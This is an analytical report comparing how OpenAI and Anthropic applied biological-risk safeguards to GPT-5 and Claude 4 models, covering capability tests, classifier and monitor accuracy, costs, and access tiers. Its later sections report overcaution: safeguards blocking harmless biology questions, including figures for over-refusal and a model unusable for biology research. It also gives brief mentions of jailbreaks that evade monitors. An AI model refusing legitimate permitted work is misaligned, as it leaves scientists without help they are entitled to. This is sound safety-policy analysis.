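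OpenAI almost certainly meant the designation to cover only gpt-5-thinking. Right after the sentence about the launch, it discusses a single model and future updates to gpt-5-thinking. It also says its Safety Advisory Group recommended High treatment for "the release of gpt-5-thinking". The broader phrase, "this launch", may be left over from OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), which was published three weeks earlier and has nearly the same sentence. The phrase was clear enough there because ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse, run code and carry out tasks online, was not released as a family of models with different safeguards.

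The Preparedness Framework also requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise a High model's risk before release. OpenAI describes no such biological safeguards for gpt-5-main. If the literal reading were correct, the company would have ignored its own policy and published evidence that it had done so, which is another reason to reject that reading.

OpenAI's later GPT-5.1 addendum covers both a fast model and a reasoning model, but it says only that OpenAI is continuing to treat "GPT-5.1" as High, as it had treated GPT-5, without distinguishing between the two. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) gives the clearest confirmation of where the line was. It calls GPT-5.5 Instant the first of OpenAI's fast "Instant" models to be treated as High, which implies that gpt-5-main was not.

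*From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a survey of OpenAI's models, argues that the company's presentation of GPT-5 "deliberately" makes the definition of a model unclear, because routing, safety mechanisms and reasoning options all become part of what the public knows as GPT-5. The inconsistent wording looks more like careless drafting than a plan. Still, the vagueness is a problem because OpenAI's policy assigns capability levels to particular systems, and someone who read that "GPT-5" was High could easily have assumed that the safeguards covered every answer.

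### What OpenAI did not publish about the other models

The GPT-5 system card focuses mainly on gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. It reports results for gpt-5-main on flattery, factual accuracy, jailbreaks and health, but its text and tables contain no biological capability score for that model. Several biological results appear only in charts, and OpenAI's commentary on those charts never mentions gpt-5-main. For the two smallest models, gpt-5-main-mini and gpt-5-thinking-nano, the appendix includes standard safety tests, such as whether they comply with requests for prohibited content, but no tests of biological capability.

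For cybersecurity, OpenAI stated that the "gpt-5 model series" did not meet the High threshold. It discussed gpt-5-thinking-mini separately because the small model had done better than the large one on simulated network attacks. OpenAI made no similar statement about biology, which left unclear whether the fast models met the High threshold there.

OpenAI may have thought the answer was too obvious to state. It had no definitive evidence that even gpt-5-thinking, the strongest of the models, could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm, so a weaker model presumably had not clearly crossed the threshold either. That argument works only if gpt-5-main was weaker in biology, and by a wide enough margin that it did not need the precaution applied to gpt-5-thinking.

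Some results from other fields are also relevant. HealthBench Hard tests models on medical questions in difficult health conversations. SimpleQA tests them on short factual questions, here without web access.

| Model | HealthBench Hard | SimpleQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 46.2% | 55% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 40.3% | 22% |
| o3 | 31.6% | 54% |
| gpt-5-main | 25.5% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 44% |
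| gpt-5-thinking-nano | not stated | 11% |

gpt-5-main did worse than gpt-5-thinking on both tests. Compared with gpt-5-thinking-mini, it was much worse at the health conversations but got more than twice as many of the factual questions right. OpenAI's choice to put the extra safeguards on gpt-5-thinking-mini and not on gpt-5-main makes sense if biological danger comes mostly from working through hard problems. If it comes mostly from recalled knowledge, gpt-5-main could be the more worrying of the two. Anthropic's tests support the first view, since Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were about equal on knowledge and differed most on long tasks. However, neither test in the table is about pathogens, so they are a poor substitute for results that OpenAI could have published.

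OpenAI had published such results for an earlier fast model, GPT-4o, the predecessor of gpt-5-main. In the April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI (2025) reported that every model it tested, including GPT-4o, beat the average human score of 40% on a set of virology troubleshooting questions. That version of the test was easier than the one OpenAI used in August, and a good score on it does not mean a model is dangerous. But the result does show that the fast models were good enough at biology to be worth testing.

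OpenAI applied biological safeguards to the smaller reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, but did not assign it a capability level. The ChatGPT agent system card had listed its predecessor, o4-mini, as not High capability in biology. OpenAI may have covered gpt-5-thinking-mini as a precaution, or because ChatGPT switches users to it automatically when they run out of messages to the larger model, but it gave neither reason.

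### How capable was gpt-5-thinking?

The biological results for gpt-5-thinking are much fuller, and they mostly show it to be about as capable as o3. SecureBio, which had also helped Anthropic build its virology tasks, ran each model ten times on each of its evaluations. The first five tests in this table are question sets, and the last four are longer design tasks, scored using helpful-only versions of the models.

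| SecureBio test | gpt-5-thinking | o3 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 41.4% ± 1.7% | 42.0% ± 0.9% | 22.6% |
| Virology Capabilities Test, text only | 46.0% ± 1.8% | 44.8% ± 3.3% | not stated |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 53.7% ± 3.2% | 58.3% ± 2.1% | 30.8% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 48.0% ± 1.3% | 49.2% ± 2.1% | 32.4% |
| World-Class Biology | 47.6% ± 2.9% | 44.1% ± 3.3% | not stated |
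| DNA fragment design | 0.975 | 1.000 | not stated |
| Fragment design with screening evasion | 0.579 | 0.493 | not stated |
| Laboratory automation | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Long virology design task | 0.825 | 0.830 | not stated |

Both models scored nearly twice as high as human experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, which Anthropic had dismissed as saturated a few months earlier. Their scores on that test differed by less than the ordinary variation between runs. The differences were larger on two other tests. The older model did better on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers practical work with high-risk human pathogens and is arguably the question set closest to OpenAI's concern, while the newer model did better on World-Class Biology, which tests rare expertise.

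It also did better on a version of the DNA design task that involved evading the checks gene synthesis companies run on orders. This result supports the High designation more than any other in the table, because an attacker might need to get past those checks. But it is one task out of nine, and SecureBio's experts found the two helpful-only models broadly similar when they questioned them by hand. The ordinary version of gpt-5-thinking refused every prompt in the design tasks.

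OpenAI's own tests gave similar results. On long questions about the stages of making a biological threat, the helpful-only version seemed able to put together information on all five stages. OpenAI had already reported the same of o3 in April. o3 still scored highest on a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge, which people usually pick up by doing the work. Every model beat the 80th-percentile score among experts with doctorates (63%), but none beat the experts' consensus answers (80%).

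An open-ended protocol test was harder for the models. OpenAI turned 108 multiple-choice questions about common published protocols into short-answer questions. For each one, it added a serious error to a protocol, described the failed result and asked how to fix the procedure. Nineteen scientists with doctorates and at least a year of laboratory experience took the same test, and their median score was 42%. All the models scored lower, including gpt-5-thinking and the best performer among them, ChatGPT agent.

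OpenAI's newest test, TroubleshootingBench, used procedures that scientists had carried out themselves and that were not available online, so a model could not do well by remembering published papers. The test had 52 protocols with three questions each. gpt-5-thinking scored highest, one percentage point ahead of o3. One point on 156 questions is one or two questions, too small a lead to support treating the two models differently.

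Mowshowitz reached the same conclusion from OpenAI's charts, finding little or no change from earlier models on any of the biological tests. He also argued that OpenAI should have run its severe-risk tests on the pro setting, because it is the strongest form of the model. OpenAI did test the pro setting for biology, reasoning that gpt-5-thinking was near the threshold and extra computation could raise some scores.

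Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, made the stronger criticism that OpenAI had not fine-tuned GPT-5 to be as capable as possible in biology to see what an attacker might achieve. OpenAI had done this with a version of one of the gpt-oss models, two models with downloadable weights that it released two days before GPT-5. It had the data to do the same with GPT-5, which was the more capable model. Adler suggested that not doing so might be one reason why OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 was High.

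SecureBio's results give Adler some support. The helpful-only gpt-5-thinking scored lower than the ordinary version on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (42.9% against 53.7%) and the Virology Capabilities Test (37.7% against 41.4%). The same happened with o3 on the pathogen test. Refusals were rare on these questions, so removing them could do little to raise scores, and the extra training may have reduced the models' ability. A version trained specifically for biology might well have scored higher than either. But OpenAI was defending against people who use the model through ChatGPT or the API, who could not retrain it as they could a downloaded model. OpenAI's choice was therefore reasonable for estimating the risk from ordinary access, but it left the upper limit of the model's ability unknown.

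### Why was o3 not High?

If o3 and gpt-5-thinking were about equally capable, it is odd that OpenAI released only gpt-5-thinking as High. In April 2025, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group determined that o3 did not reach the High threshold. In the same system card, OpenAI wrote that several of its biological tests indicated that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known threats, and that it expected models to cross the threshold "in the near future". In August, it also described gpt-5-thinking as "on the cusp", but applied the High designation.

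One of the April results even looks more concerning than the August ones. A helpful-only o3 with web access scored 43% on the open-ended protocol test, just above the median expert. In July, OpenAI removed more cases in which the model could have found the answers online and published a lower score for it. After that correction, every model scored below the experts. But OpenAI made its decision on o3 before the correction, when the published results put o3 above a human benchmark that gpt-5-thinking later failed to reach.

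The two launches differed less in practice than their labels suggest, because o3 already had biological monitoring. Before releasing o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI had deployed a reasoning model that watched for biological and chemical risk and could block their answers. In a test, this monitor missed four of 309 conversations that red-teamers had flagged as unsafe. OpenAI acknowledged that the test did not simulate attackers who change tactics after being blocked, and said it relied on human monitoring for those. It had also filtered some dangerous material out of the training data and trained the models to refuse high-risk biological requests.

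The High designation also formally requires OpenAI to produce a Safeguards Report, which the Safety Advisory Group uses to decide whether the protections are good enough for release. OpenAI produced one for gpt-5-thinking but did not have to for o3. In April, o3 was officially below the High threshold and its monitoring was voluntary, so OpenAI could have weakened the monitoring without breaking its commitment about High models.

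OpenAI best explained the change in its system card for ChatGPT agent, the first release it treated as High. It argued that each recent gain in capability might look minor, but that several together could carry a model over the threshold. This is a sensible answer to the problem of gradual change, which Anthropic had also recognised in its creative biology test. Some evidence from SecureBio supported the argument in the agent's case. The agent correctly answered four of SecureBio's ten difficult questions, which depended on searching the scientific literature, while o3 had averaged 1.5. SecureBio also thought that the agent's ability to combine many sources gave it some qualitatively new capabilities that would be useful to a malicious actor.

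The argument fits gpt-5-thinking less well, because that model was roughly level with o3 and behind the agent on the protocol test. But the agent had set a precedent by August. OpenAI would have found it hard to explain why its new leading reasoning model, which could browse the web by default in ChatGPT, needed less protection than a product launched three weeks earlier.

The availability of safeguards may also have mattered. If OpenAI had rated o3 High in April, it could not have released the model until the Safety Advisory Group was satisfied with the safeguards. By July, OpenAI had a fuller set of protections ready. It has published no evidence that this influenced its decision on o3, and its framework allows the group to use judgement instead of a fixed score. But the availability of safeguards would explain the timing of the designation, which the test results do not.

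### Readiness as a reason

OpenAI's main reason for GPT-5's safeguards was to prepare for more capable updates. It could find faults in its monitoring and enforcement while the risk was still fairly low, and it would not need to add a whole new system when an update turned out to be more dangerous. GPT-5 was also the first model treated as High that OpenAI offered through its API, where the company often deals with another company's software instead of directly with the person asking.

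The expectation behind this proved right. In April 2026, SecureBio tested early versions of GPT-5.5 and found that they exceeded all its expert human scores on tests of biological knowledge.

Readiness, though, is a weak reason for applying the full safeguards to some GPT-5 models and not others. It explains why OpenAI would want to run them on at least one widely used model, but not why the others could do without them. OpenAI would keep updating the fast model, gpt-5-main, too. At launch, it said that it planned to combine the fast and reasoning models into one "in the near future", after which there would be no separate fast model to leave out. OpenAI would have needed evidence about gpt-5-main itself to justify leaving it out.

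### A comparison or an inherited boundary?

The closest thing to a published rationale is in the o3 system card. OpenAI wrote that its reasoning models had become meaningfully more capable because they could reason and use more computation while answering, and that it was deploying new safeguards in response. A boundary between reasoning models and fast models follows naturally from this. It is also easy to apply, because it does not require new human trials for every small model in a family.

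GPT-5's biological safeguards cover the pro setting and the successors of o3 and o4-mini, the two models for which OpenAI had introduced biological monitoring in April. The successors of GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-nano, none of which was a reasoning model, are not covered. This is not quite a division between reasoning models and the rest, because OpenAI classes gpt-5-thinking-nano, the successor of GPT-4.1-nano, as a reasoning model but does not list it among the models with safeguards. OpenAI never said it chose the models by their predecessors, but it seems to have largely carried an existing division over into the new product.

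Anthropic kept Sonnet 4 at ASL-2 even in extended thinking mode. Under a rule like OpenAI's, Sonnet 4 would probably have needed the stronger safeguards whenever a user turned that mode on. Anthropic instead relied on tests that compared Sonnet 4 with Opus 4.

Anthropic required a positive case that a model was far enough below a dangerous capability before using the lower safeguard level. Under that rule, o3 would probably have needed the stricter level in April 2025, because OpenAI could hardly have made that case while calling the model "on the cusp" of such a capability. OpenAI would also have had to make a case for gpt-5-main, which might have been easy, since that model was weaker than gpt-5-thinking on most of the tests where OpenAI reported results for both.

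Anthropic published figures for Sonnet 4 detailed enough for outsiders to question its decision to leave the model in the lighter safeguard tier. OpenAI also left gpt-5-main in its lighter tier, but it published no written biological finding for that model that readers could check in the same way.

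## What did the heavier tier add, and what did it cost to run?

Sonnet 4 and gpt-5-main still had safety training, and their developers' usage rules applied to them. The heavier tier added layers around the model for cases where training failed. A developer can easily run some of these layers on only one of the models it releases together, but others protect the whole company.

### Anthropic's layers

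| Layer | Opus 4 (ASL-3) | Sonnet 4 (ASL-2) |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | yes | yes |
| Real-time classifiers | on prompts and answers, at first only for biological weapons | none described |
| Offline monitoring | dedicated monitors for jailbreaks and harmful conversations | general misuse detection |
| Account enforcement | under the usage policy | under the usage policy |
| Rewards for reporting jailbreaks | $1,500 to $26,000 | required, amount not stated |
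| Vetted access for scientists | exemptions from some classifier blocks | not needed |
| Weight security | ASL-3 standard | ASL-2 standard required, actual level not stated |

The main addition was real-time classifiers. Anthropic first sorted the uses of its models into three groups: prohibited, clearly permissible, and permissible but relevant to weapons. It calls this list a constitution, hence the name Constitutional Classifiers. It then generated example prompts and answers for each group and trained the classifiers on them. The third group is the hardest because a vaccine researcher and an attacker may ask the same laboratory question.

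At launch, the classifiers covered only biological weapons, not the chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons also included in the CBRN-3 threshold. Anthropic was considering whether to extend them. Until it did, questions about nerve agents got no more real-time filtering on Opus 4 than on Sonnet 4.

The offline monitors check conversations afterwards, so they cannot stop an answer, but they can be slower and more powerful than the real-time classifiers because no user is waiting for them. Anthropic uses them to estimate how often the classifiers miss something and how often they block legitimate work. It also pays outside firms to search forums and black markets for jailbreaks. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the company can often adjust the classifiers against a new jailbreak within one to ten days, while a new kind of defence would take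 weeks or months.

Organisations with a legitimate need can apply for an exemption from some of the classifiers' blocks. Anthropic vets each applicant by hand, checking whether it is genuine, how well it protects its systems and whether it has followed the usage policy. Anthropic continues to monitor exempt users and can turn the classifiers back on.

The full ASL-2 standard still applied to Sonnet 4. Besides the measures in the table, the standard requires Anthropic to filter the data that customers use to fine-tune a model and to check that the fine-tuned model still refuses harmful requests.

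In one of Anthropic's tests, Sonnet 4 did slightly better without the new safeguards than Opus 4 did with them. Anthropic sent each model tens of thousands of plainly prohibited requests, on subjects from ransomware to bioweapons, and counted the harmless responses.

| Model | Harmless responses |
|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 98.43% ± 0.30% |
| Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards | 98.76% ± 0.27% |
| Sonnet 4 | 98.99% ± 0.23% |

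The difference between Sonnet 4 and the protected Opus 4 is within the margins of error. When Anthropic reran the biology prompts with the safeguards on, the safeguards blocked every harmful answer to those prompts, which removed about a fifth of Opus 4's harmful answers in the test. Anthropic attributes Opus 4's lower score partly to its greater ability in biology, since a more capable model can do more harm when it fails to refuse.

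The test provides little evidence of how well ASL-3 serves its main purpose, though. It used simple, single requests, whereas Anthropic designed the classifiers to stop people who persistently try to get around a model's refusals.

### OpenAI's layers

| Layer | gpt-5-thinking (including pro) and gpt-5-thinking-mini | gpt-5-main |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training | safe-completions, plus training on a taxonomy of biological threats | safe-completions |
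| Real-time classifiers | topic classifier, then reasoning monitor | none described |
| Monitoring of conversations | automated scans and review by biological threat experts | not described for biology |
| Account bans | for trying to create a biological threat | not described for biology |
| Controls on developers | safety_identifier field, possible identity checks | not described |
| Vetted access for scientists | programme in preparation | not needed |
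| Weight security | shared by the GPT-5 models | shared by the GPT-5 models |

OpenAI's real-time system first uses a fast classifier to check whether the content is about biology. If it is, a slower reasoning model determines where the answer falls in OpenAI's taxonomy of biological threats and whether the user may see it.

The most important categories in the taxonomy are weaponisation, high-risk dual-use biology and low-risk dual-use biology. Low-risk content includes general scientific explanations. High-risk content includes anything that would meaningfully help someone design, modify, propagate or deploy a self-replicating biological agent. OpenAI acknowledges that this category can include work on vaccines and medicines, so the heavier tier deliberately withheld some useful help from legitimate scientists.

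When GPT-5 launched, OpenAI said it was building an access programme to reduce this problem. Vetted customers in fields such as biodefence would get detailed answers to dual-use questions, but OpenAI would still block help with weapons. Because the programme was unfinished, researchers could not yet rely on it.

Developers who use OpenAI's API can label each of their app's users with the safety_identifier field, which lets OpenAI act against one person without cutting off the whole app. If OpenAI sees repeated requests for harmful biological information, it recommends that the developer use the field, and it may withdraw access if the developer refuses. It may also withhold answers from flagged users until its monitor has checked the answers, and ask developers for payment or identity information. These measures put some of the burden of the heavier tier on other companies.

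OpenAI says safe-completion training made its fast model, gpt-5-main, better than GPT-4o at handling requests for illicit help, both violent and non-violent, and the improvements were statistically significant. Those categories are much broader than biology, so the results are only indirect evidence about how gpt-5-main handled questions about pathogens.

For the heavier tier, OpenAI measured how well the models' training worked without outer layers such as monitors and bans. On difficult prompts from red-teamers with relevant doctorates, gpt-5-thinking responded acceptably 92.1% of the time and gpt-5-thinking-mini 93.6%, compared with 82.9% for o3. The outer layers were meant to catch the remaining 6% to 8%. OpenAI did not publish this result for gpt-5-main, for which it described no outer layers against biological misuse.

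### Which safeguards can cover one model alone?

A developer can easily confine a real-time classifier to one model, because it chooses which conversations to send through the classifier. It can also easily move the classifier to another model. OpenAI reused its monitors from ChatGPT agent, and before the Claude 4 launch, Anthropic had outside testers attack its ASL-3 classifiers running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, an ASL-2 model. Anthropic could almost certainly have put the same classifiers on Sonnet 4.

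If OpenAI suspends an account over conversations with gpt-5-thinking, the user presumably loses access to the fast model, gpt-5-main, too. This gives gpt-5-main some protection, but only against people who have also misused one of the monitored models.

Most measures that protect model weights apply across the whole company. Anthropic used more than 100 security controls for ASL-3. Its laptops block software that is not on an approved list, which protects everything an engineer can reach, including the weights of ASL-2 models. Changes to sensitive code need additional review. Anyone who wants access to model weights has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires. In May 2025, 5.2% of employees worked on security or related tasks.

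Egress limits, the measure most specific to AI, restrict how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold the model weights. The weights are very large files, so stealing them would take time and might be noticed. Anthropic described its limits as preliminary and expected to tighten them. In principle, it could apply them only to the systems that hold Opus 4, but it would then have to keep the two models' weights separate.

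Anthropic does not say whether it protected Sonnet 4's weights as strictly as Opus 4's. Sonnet 4's weights probably got most of the new protection, because Anthropic describes the controls as protecting "model weights" in general, and the two-person rule as applying to any employee who needs access to them. But the company committed only to the ASL-2 security standard for Sonnet 4, so it could have protected those weights less strictly without breaking its policy. It does not say whether the two models' weights were in the same environments. It also requires outside partners that host its ASL-3 models to have equivalent security, but does not say whether this applied to Sonnet 4. OpenAI is clearer, because it describes its weight security as covering "the GPT-5 models" together.

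Anthropic also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard shortly before applying it. The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but version 2.2 of the RSP excluded all sophisticated insiders, meaning anyone who has continuing access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Anthropic called this a minor revision, but the standard no longer required protection against the employees best placed to steal a model.

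Keeping Sonnet 4 at ASL-2 therefore probably saved Anthropic little on security. The savings would have come mainly from running the classifiers and dedicated monitors on fewer conversations.

### What the classifiers cost in computing

When Anthropic launched Opus 4, it said its testing pointed to a "moderate" computing overhead but gave no figure. The nearest published figure is from January 2025, when Sharma, Tong and colleagues estimated in *Constitutional Classifiers* that an earlier version of the classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running a model.

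Sharma and colleagues based this estimate on 1,000 prompts and answers from real Claude traffic. The prompts averaged 19,323 tokens (words or parts of words) and the answers 607. One classifier read the prompt and another read the answer, so prompts made up 97% of what the classifiers had to process. They then used Anthropic's list prices to compare the cost of the classifiers with the cost of the model being guarded, assuming an efficient setup.

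The percentage also depends on which model the classifiers guard, because the same classifiers add a larger percentage to the cost of a cheaper model. Sharma and colleagues built their classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, and used them to guard the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic's launch price per token for Opus 4 was five times its price for Sonnet 4, so by this method the same classifiers would have added about five times as large a percentage to the cost of Sonnet 4 as to the cost of Opus 4. That would have been a good commercial reason to leave Sonnet 4 out of the heavier tier, though Anthropic did not give it as one.

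The computing power needed soon fell. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared four designs. The table sets the oldest design's compute use at 100.

| Design | Computing cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt | 150 | 0.038% |
| A cheap classifier first, then a better one if needed | 27.8 | 0.036% |
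| A probe first, then a probe and a classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Reading the prompt and answer together made the safeguard more robust but also more expensive to run. Cunningham and colleagues reduced the cost by running a cheaper check on all traffic and sending only about a tenth of it to the better classifier. Part of the saving came from newer classifier models and more efficient software.

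The last design replaces the first-stage classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on numbers the guarded model already produces as it writes, so it adds almost no computation. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. Developers have to train a probe on the internal workings of a particular model, so they can't simply move it to a sibling model as they can a separate classifier. But Cunningham and colleagues showed that this training was feasible for Sonnet 4 by doing it in their experiments.

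Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the last design would add roughly 1% to computing costs if the company applied it to Opus 4's traffic. Computing cost may have been a serious reason to protect only one of the two Claude 4 models in May 2025, but it was a weak one by early 2026.

OpenAI did not publish an overhead for GPT-5. Its design saves money in a similar way, by sending only the content that a topic classifier identifies as biology to the more expensive reasoning monitor. The total cost therefore depends heavily on how much of GPT-5's traffic is about biology, which OpenAI did not disclose either.

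### How often Anthropic's classifiers blocked harmless questions

Sharma and colleagues' first prototype refused about 44% of Claude's ordinary traffic, far too much for a commercial product. Their improved version, which targeted chemical weapons, raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in the 5,000 conversations they tested.

The effect on chemistry questions was much larger than that average. In a set of 1,000 chemistry questions from real users, the classifiers blocked 3.4% that the model itself had not refused, about nine times the increase in refusals on ordinary traffic. The classifiers also made more errors on harder questions, wrongly flagging 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad academic test, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, a graduate-level test.

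The classifiers on Opus 4 covered biology instead of chemistry, and Anthropic had considerably reduced false positives before deploying them. The same pattern probably still applied. A classifier for biological weapons would rarely interrupt someone asking for help with a spreadsheet, but would be more likely to interrupt a virologist, especially one with an advanced question. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes, which suggests that the small ones lacked enough scientific knowledge. But larger classifiers cost more to run, and Anthropic deployed smaller ones than it had tested in an earlier public challenge. The company acknowledged that the deployed classifiers might also be less robust.

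Anthropic reports that refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% with the January 2025 classifiers to 0.05% with the version that uses a probe. But when Cunningham and colleagues retested the older design, it refused only 0.073% of real traffic, which makes the fall about a third. Much of the improvement therefore came before the new design, from better training or different settings. The 0.073% may also be closer to what Opus 4's users experienced, although Cunningham and colleagues do not say that they tested the same system.

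### How accurate were OpenAI's monitors?

OpenAI reports accuracy as precision and recall. Precision is the share of a classifier's alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases that it catches.

| Monitor | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | 0.737 | 0.960 |
| Reasoning monitor, on hard cases | 0.647 | 0.838 |

About a quarter of the conversations that the topic classifier flagged in its test were not about biology. These errors do little harm to users, because the reasoning monitor checks the content before blocking it, but OpenAI pays for the unnecessary checks. The classifier also missed 4% of the biology conversations, and the reasoning monitor does not check conversations that the classifier misses.

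The reasoning monitor had a precision of 0.647, meaning that 35% of its alarms were wrong, on a deliberately difficult test set that included borderline questions and jailbreaks an earlier version had missed. This is not the share of harmless questions that the monitor blocked, either in the test or in ordinary use.

To compare the test with ordinary use, suppose the test contained 500 dangerous and 500 harmless cases, since OpenAI did not publish the actual numbers. In ordinary use, suppose people ask 100,000 harmless biology questions and 10 dangerous ones, and the monitor wrongly flags one in a thousand of the harmless questions, because most are far from borderline.

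| | Hard test set | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous questions | 500 | 10 |
| Dangerous questions flagged | 419 | 8 |
| Harmless questions | 500 | 100,000 |
| Harmless questions flagged | 229 | 100 |
| Precision | 0.647 | 0.074 |
| Share of harmless questions flagged | 45.8% | 0.1% |

In this example, precision is much worse in ordinary use, even though a harmless question is far less likely to be blocked. Precision depends on how common dangerous questions are, and they are presumably very rare in ordinary use. OpenAI did not publish the share of harmless questions that GPT-5's safeguards blocked, which is the figure needed to work out how much they inconvenienced people.

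OpenAI deliberately favoured recall over precision. It said that its safeguards would sometimes block safe uses, and that it thought its policy was more likely to be too strict than too loose. Even so, the monitor missed about 16% of the dangerous cases in a difficult test set. The monitor would probably do better on a more typical set, since OpenAI had included jailbreaks that the previous version failed to catch.

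These figures also leave out the help that OpenAI withheld on purpose. If a vaccine researcher asks for detailed help modifying a virus and the monitor blocks the answer, the block counts as correct under OpenAI's taxonomy. A monitor with perfect precision could therefore still seriously obstruct legitimate biology.

### What it meant for biologists

Neither company published how often its safeguards got in the way of professional biologists in 2025. The clearest evidence is from 2026 and concerns later Claude models with different safeguards. It shows how such safeguards can hinder scientists, but not how much they hindered users of Opus 4 or GPT-5.

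Claude Fable 5, a model from 2026, sends another model any requests that Anthropic considers dual-use, including those about virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Fable 5 therefore "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development".

Silicon Canals reported that journalists at The Verge and Business Insider also had trouble with Fable 5, because its biology classifier reacted to questions with no plausible connection to biosecurity. Anthropic later adjusted the safeguards and expected far fewer interruptions to everyday questions about health and education, but it kept the restrictions on dual-use research.

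*BioFirewall* (2026) compared how three Claude models responded to toxin sequences and harmless biological sequences.

| Model | Refused to engage with toxins | Refused to engage with harmless sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

Sonnet 5 refused nearly six times as many harmless sequences as Opus 4.8, but only slightly more toxins. A developer can therefore put very different burdens on biologists while blocking similar amounts of dangerous material. Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had released at ASL-2, refused almost none of either kind of sequence. The figures combine refusals by the models with blocks by the classifiers around them, so it is unclear how much of the burden came from the extra layers.

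## Did the split protect launch dates and the product range?

The extra safeguards used computing power and sometimes blocked harmless questions, so both companies had a commercial reason to leave some models without them. Both released their full set of models on launch day. But a developer can also do that by preparing early or by setting itself less demanding requirements, and there is better evidence for those explanations than for the split.

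### Who could use which model at launch

Anthropic's launch announcement offered Sonnet 4 to everyone and Opus 4 only to subscribers, which put all free users in the lighter tier. OpenAI did not divide its customers this way. Free ChatGPT users could choose gpt-5-thinking for one message a day, according to BGR's *GPT-5 Is Available For Free To All ChatGPT Accounts*, and the router could send more of their messages to it.

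| Where | Heavier tier | Lighter tier |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, free plan | none | Sonnet 4 |
| Claude Pro, Max, Team and Enterprise | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
| Anthropic's API, Amazon Bedrock, Google Vertex AI | Opus 4, $15 / $75 | Sonnet 4, $3 / $15 |
| ChatGPT, free plan | gpt-5-thinking, one chosen message a day | gpt-5-main |
| ChatGPT Plus, $20 a month | gpt-5-thinking, 200 chosen messages a week | gpt-5-main |
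| ChatGPT Pro, $200 a month | gpt-5-thinking, unlimited | gpt-5-main, unlimited |
| OpenAI's API | gpt-5, $1.25 / $10; gpt-5-mini, $0.25 / $2 | gpt-5-chat-latest, $1.25 / $10; gpt-5-nano, $0.05 / $0.40 |

The API prices are per million input tokens and per million output tokens. The plan prices come from VentureBeat. Free users could send ordinary GPT-5 ten messages every five hours, and Plus users could send it 80 every three hours. Once they reached the limit, ChatGPT switched them to a mini version.

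Sonnet 4 was very important to Anthropic's business. It cost a fifth as much as Opus 4 and did just as well on SWE-bench, a test of real software repairs (72.7% against 72.5%). GitHub planned to use it for the new coding agent in GitHub Copilot. Opus 4 was better in most other fields and on tasks lasting hours, but many programmers could do their work with the cheaper model, without a biology classifier screening their requests.

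Anthropic could protect Opus 4 while still offering it on other companies' platforms. It reports that the real-time classifiers worked consistently across environments, while offline monitoring differed in some technical details. Anthropic also charged the same for Opus 4 as for earlier Opus models, so it either absorbed the cost of the new safeguards or made up for it elsewhere.

In OpenAI's API, by contrast, the model sold as "gpt-5" is ChatGPT's reasoning model, which belongs to the heavier safeguard tier (*Introducing GPT‑5 for developers*, 2025). A developer who wanted quick answers could set its reasoning effort to "minimal" and would still be using that model. OpenAI also sold ChatGPT's fast model through the API, as gpt-5-chat-latest, at the same price per token.

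The reasoning model was also the default in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding tool, and GPT-5 launched the same day across Microsoft's products, including Microsoft 365 Copilot and Azure AI Foundry. Neowin's *OpenAI officially launches GPT-5 for all ChatGPT users* reported that GitHub was adding GPT-5 to every paid Copilot plan. OpenAI therefore put its biological monitoring on a model it was promoting heavily to programmers, who have little reason to ask about viruses. This fits poorly with the idea that OpenAI split the safeguards to spare its most valuable customers.

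### How much use fell under the heavier tier?

Most ChatGPT users probably didn't reach the heavier tier on a given day. On 10 August, three days after the launch, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted figures from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The share of free users who used a reasoning model each day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus users from 7% to 24%.

Altman did not say how many people were on each plan, so any combined figure depends on an assumed share for each. If 5% of users across the two groups paid for Plus, about 8% of all users in those groups used a reasoning model each day. If 20% paid, about 10% did. Either way, roughly nine in ten users got all their answers on a given day from models in the lighter tier. This assumes that Altman counted gpt-5-thinking-mini, which also had the safeguards, as a reasoning model.

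On the same assumptions, the earlier figure was no more than about 2%. OpenAI was already monitoring o3 and o4-mini for biological risk before GPT-5, but, as Willison remarked, few people had picked them from ChatGPT's menu. The router brought reasoning, and the biological monitoring that came with it, to people who had never asked for reasoning. The split still left most users outside the heavier tier, but the launch put several times as many inside it as before.

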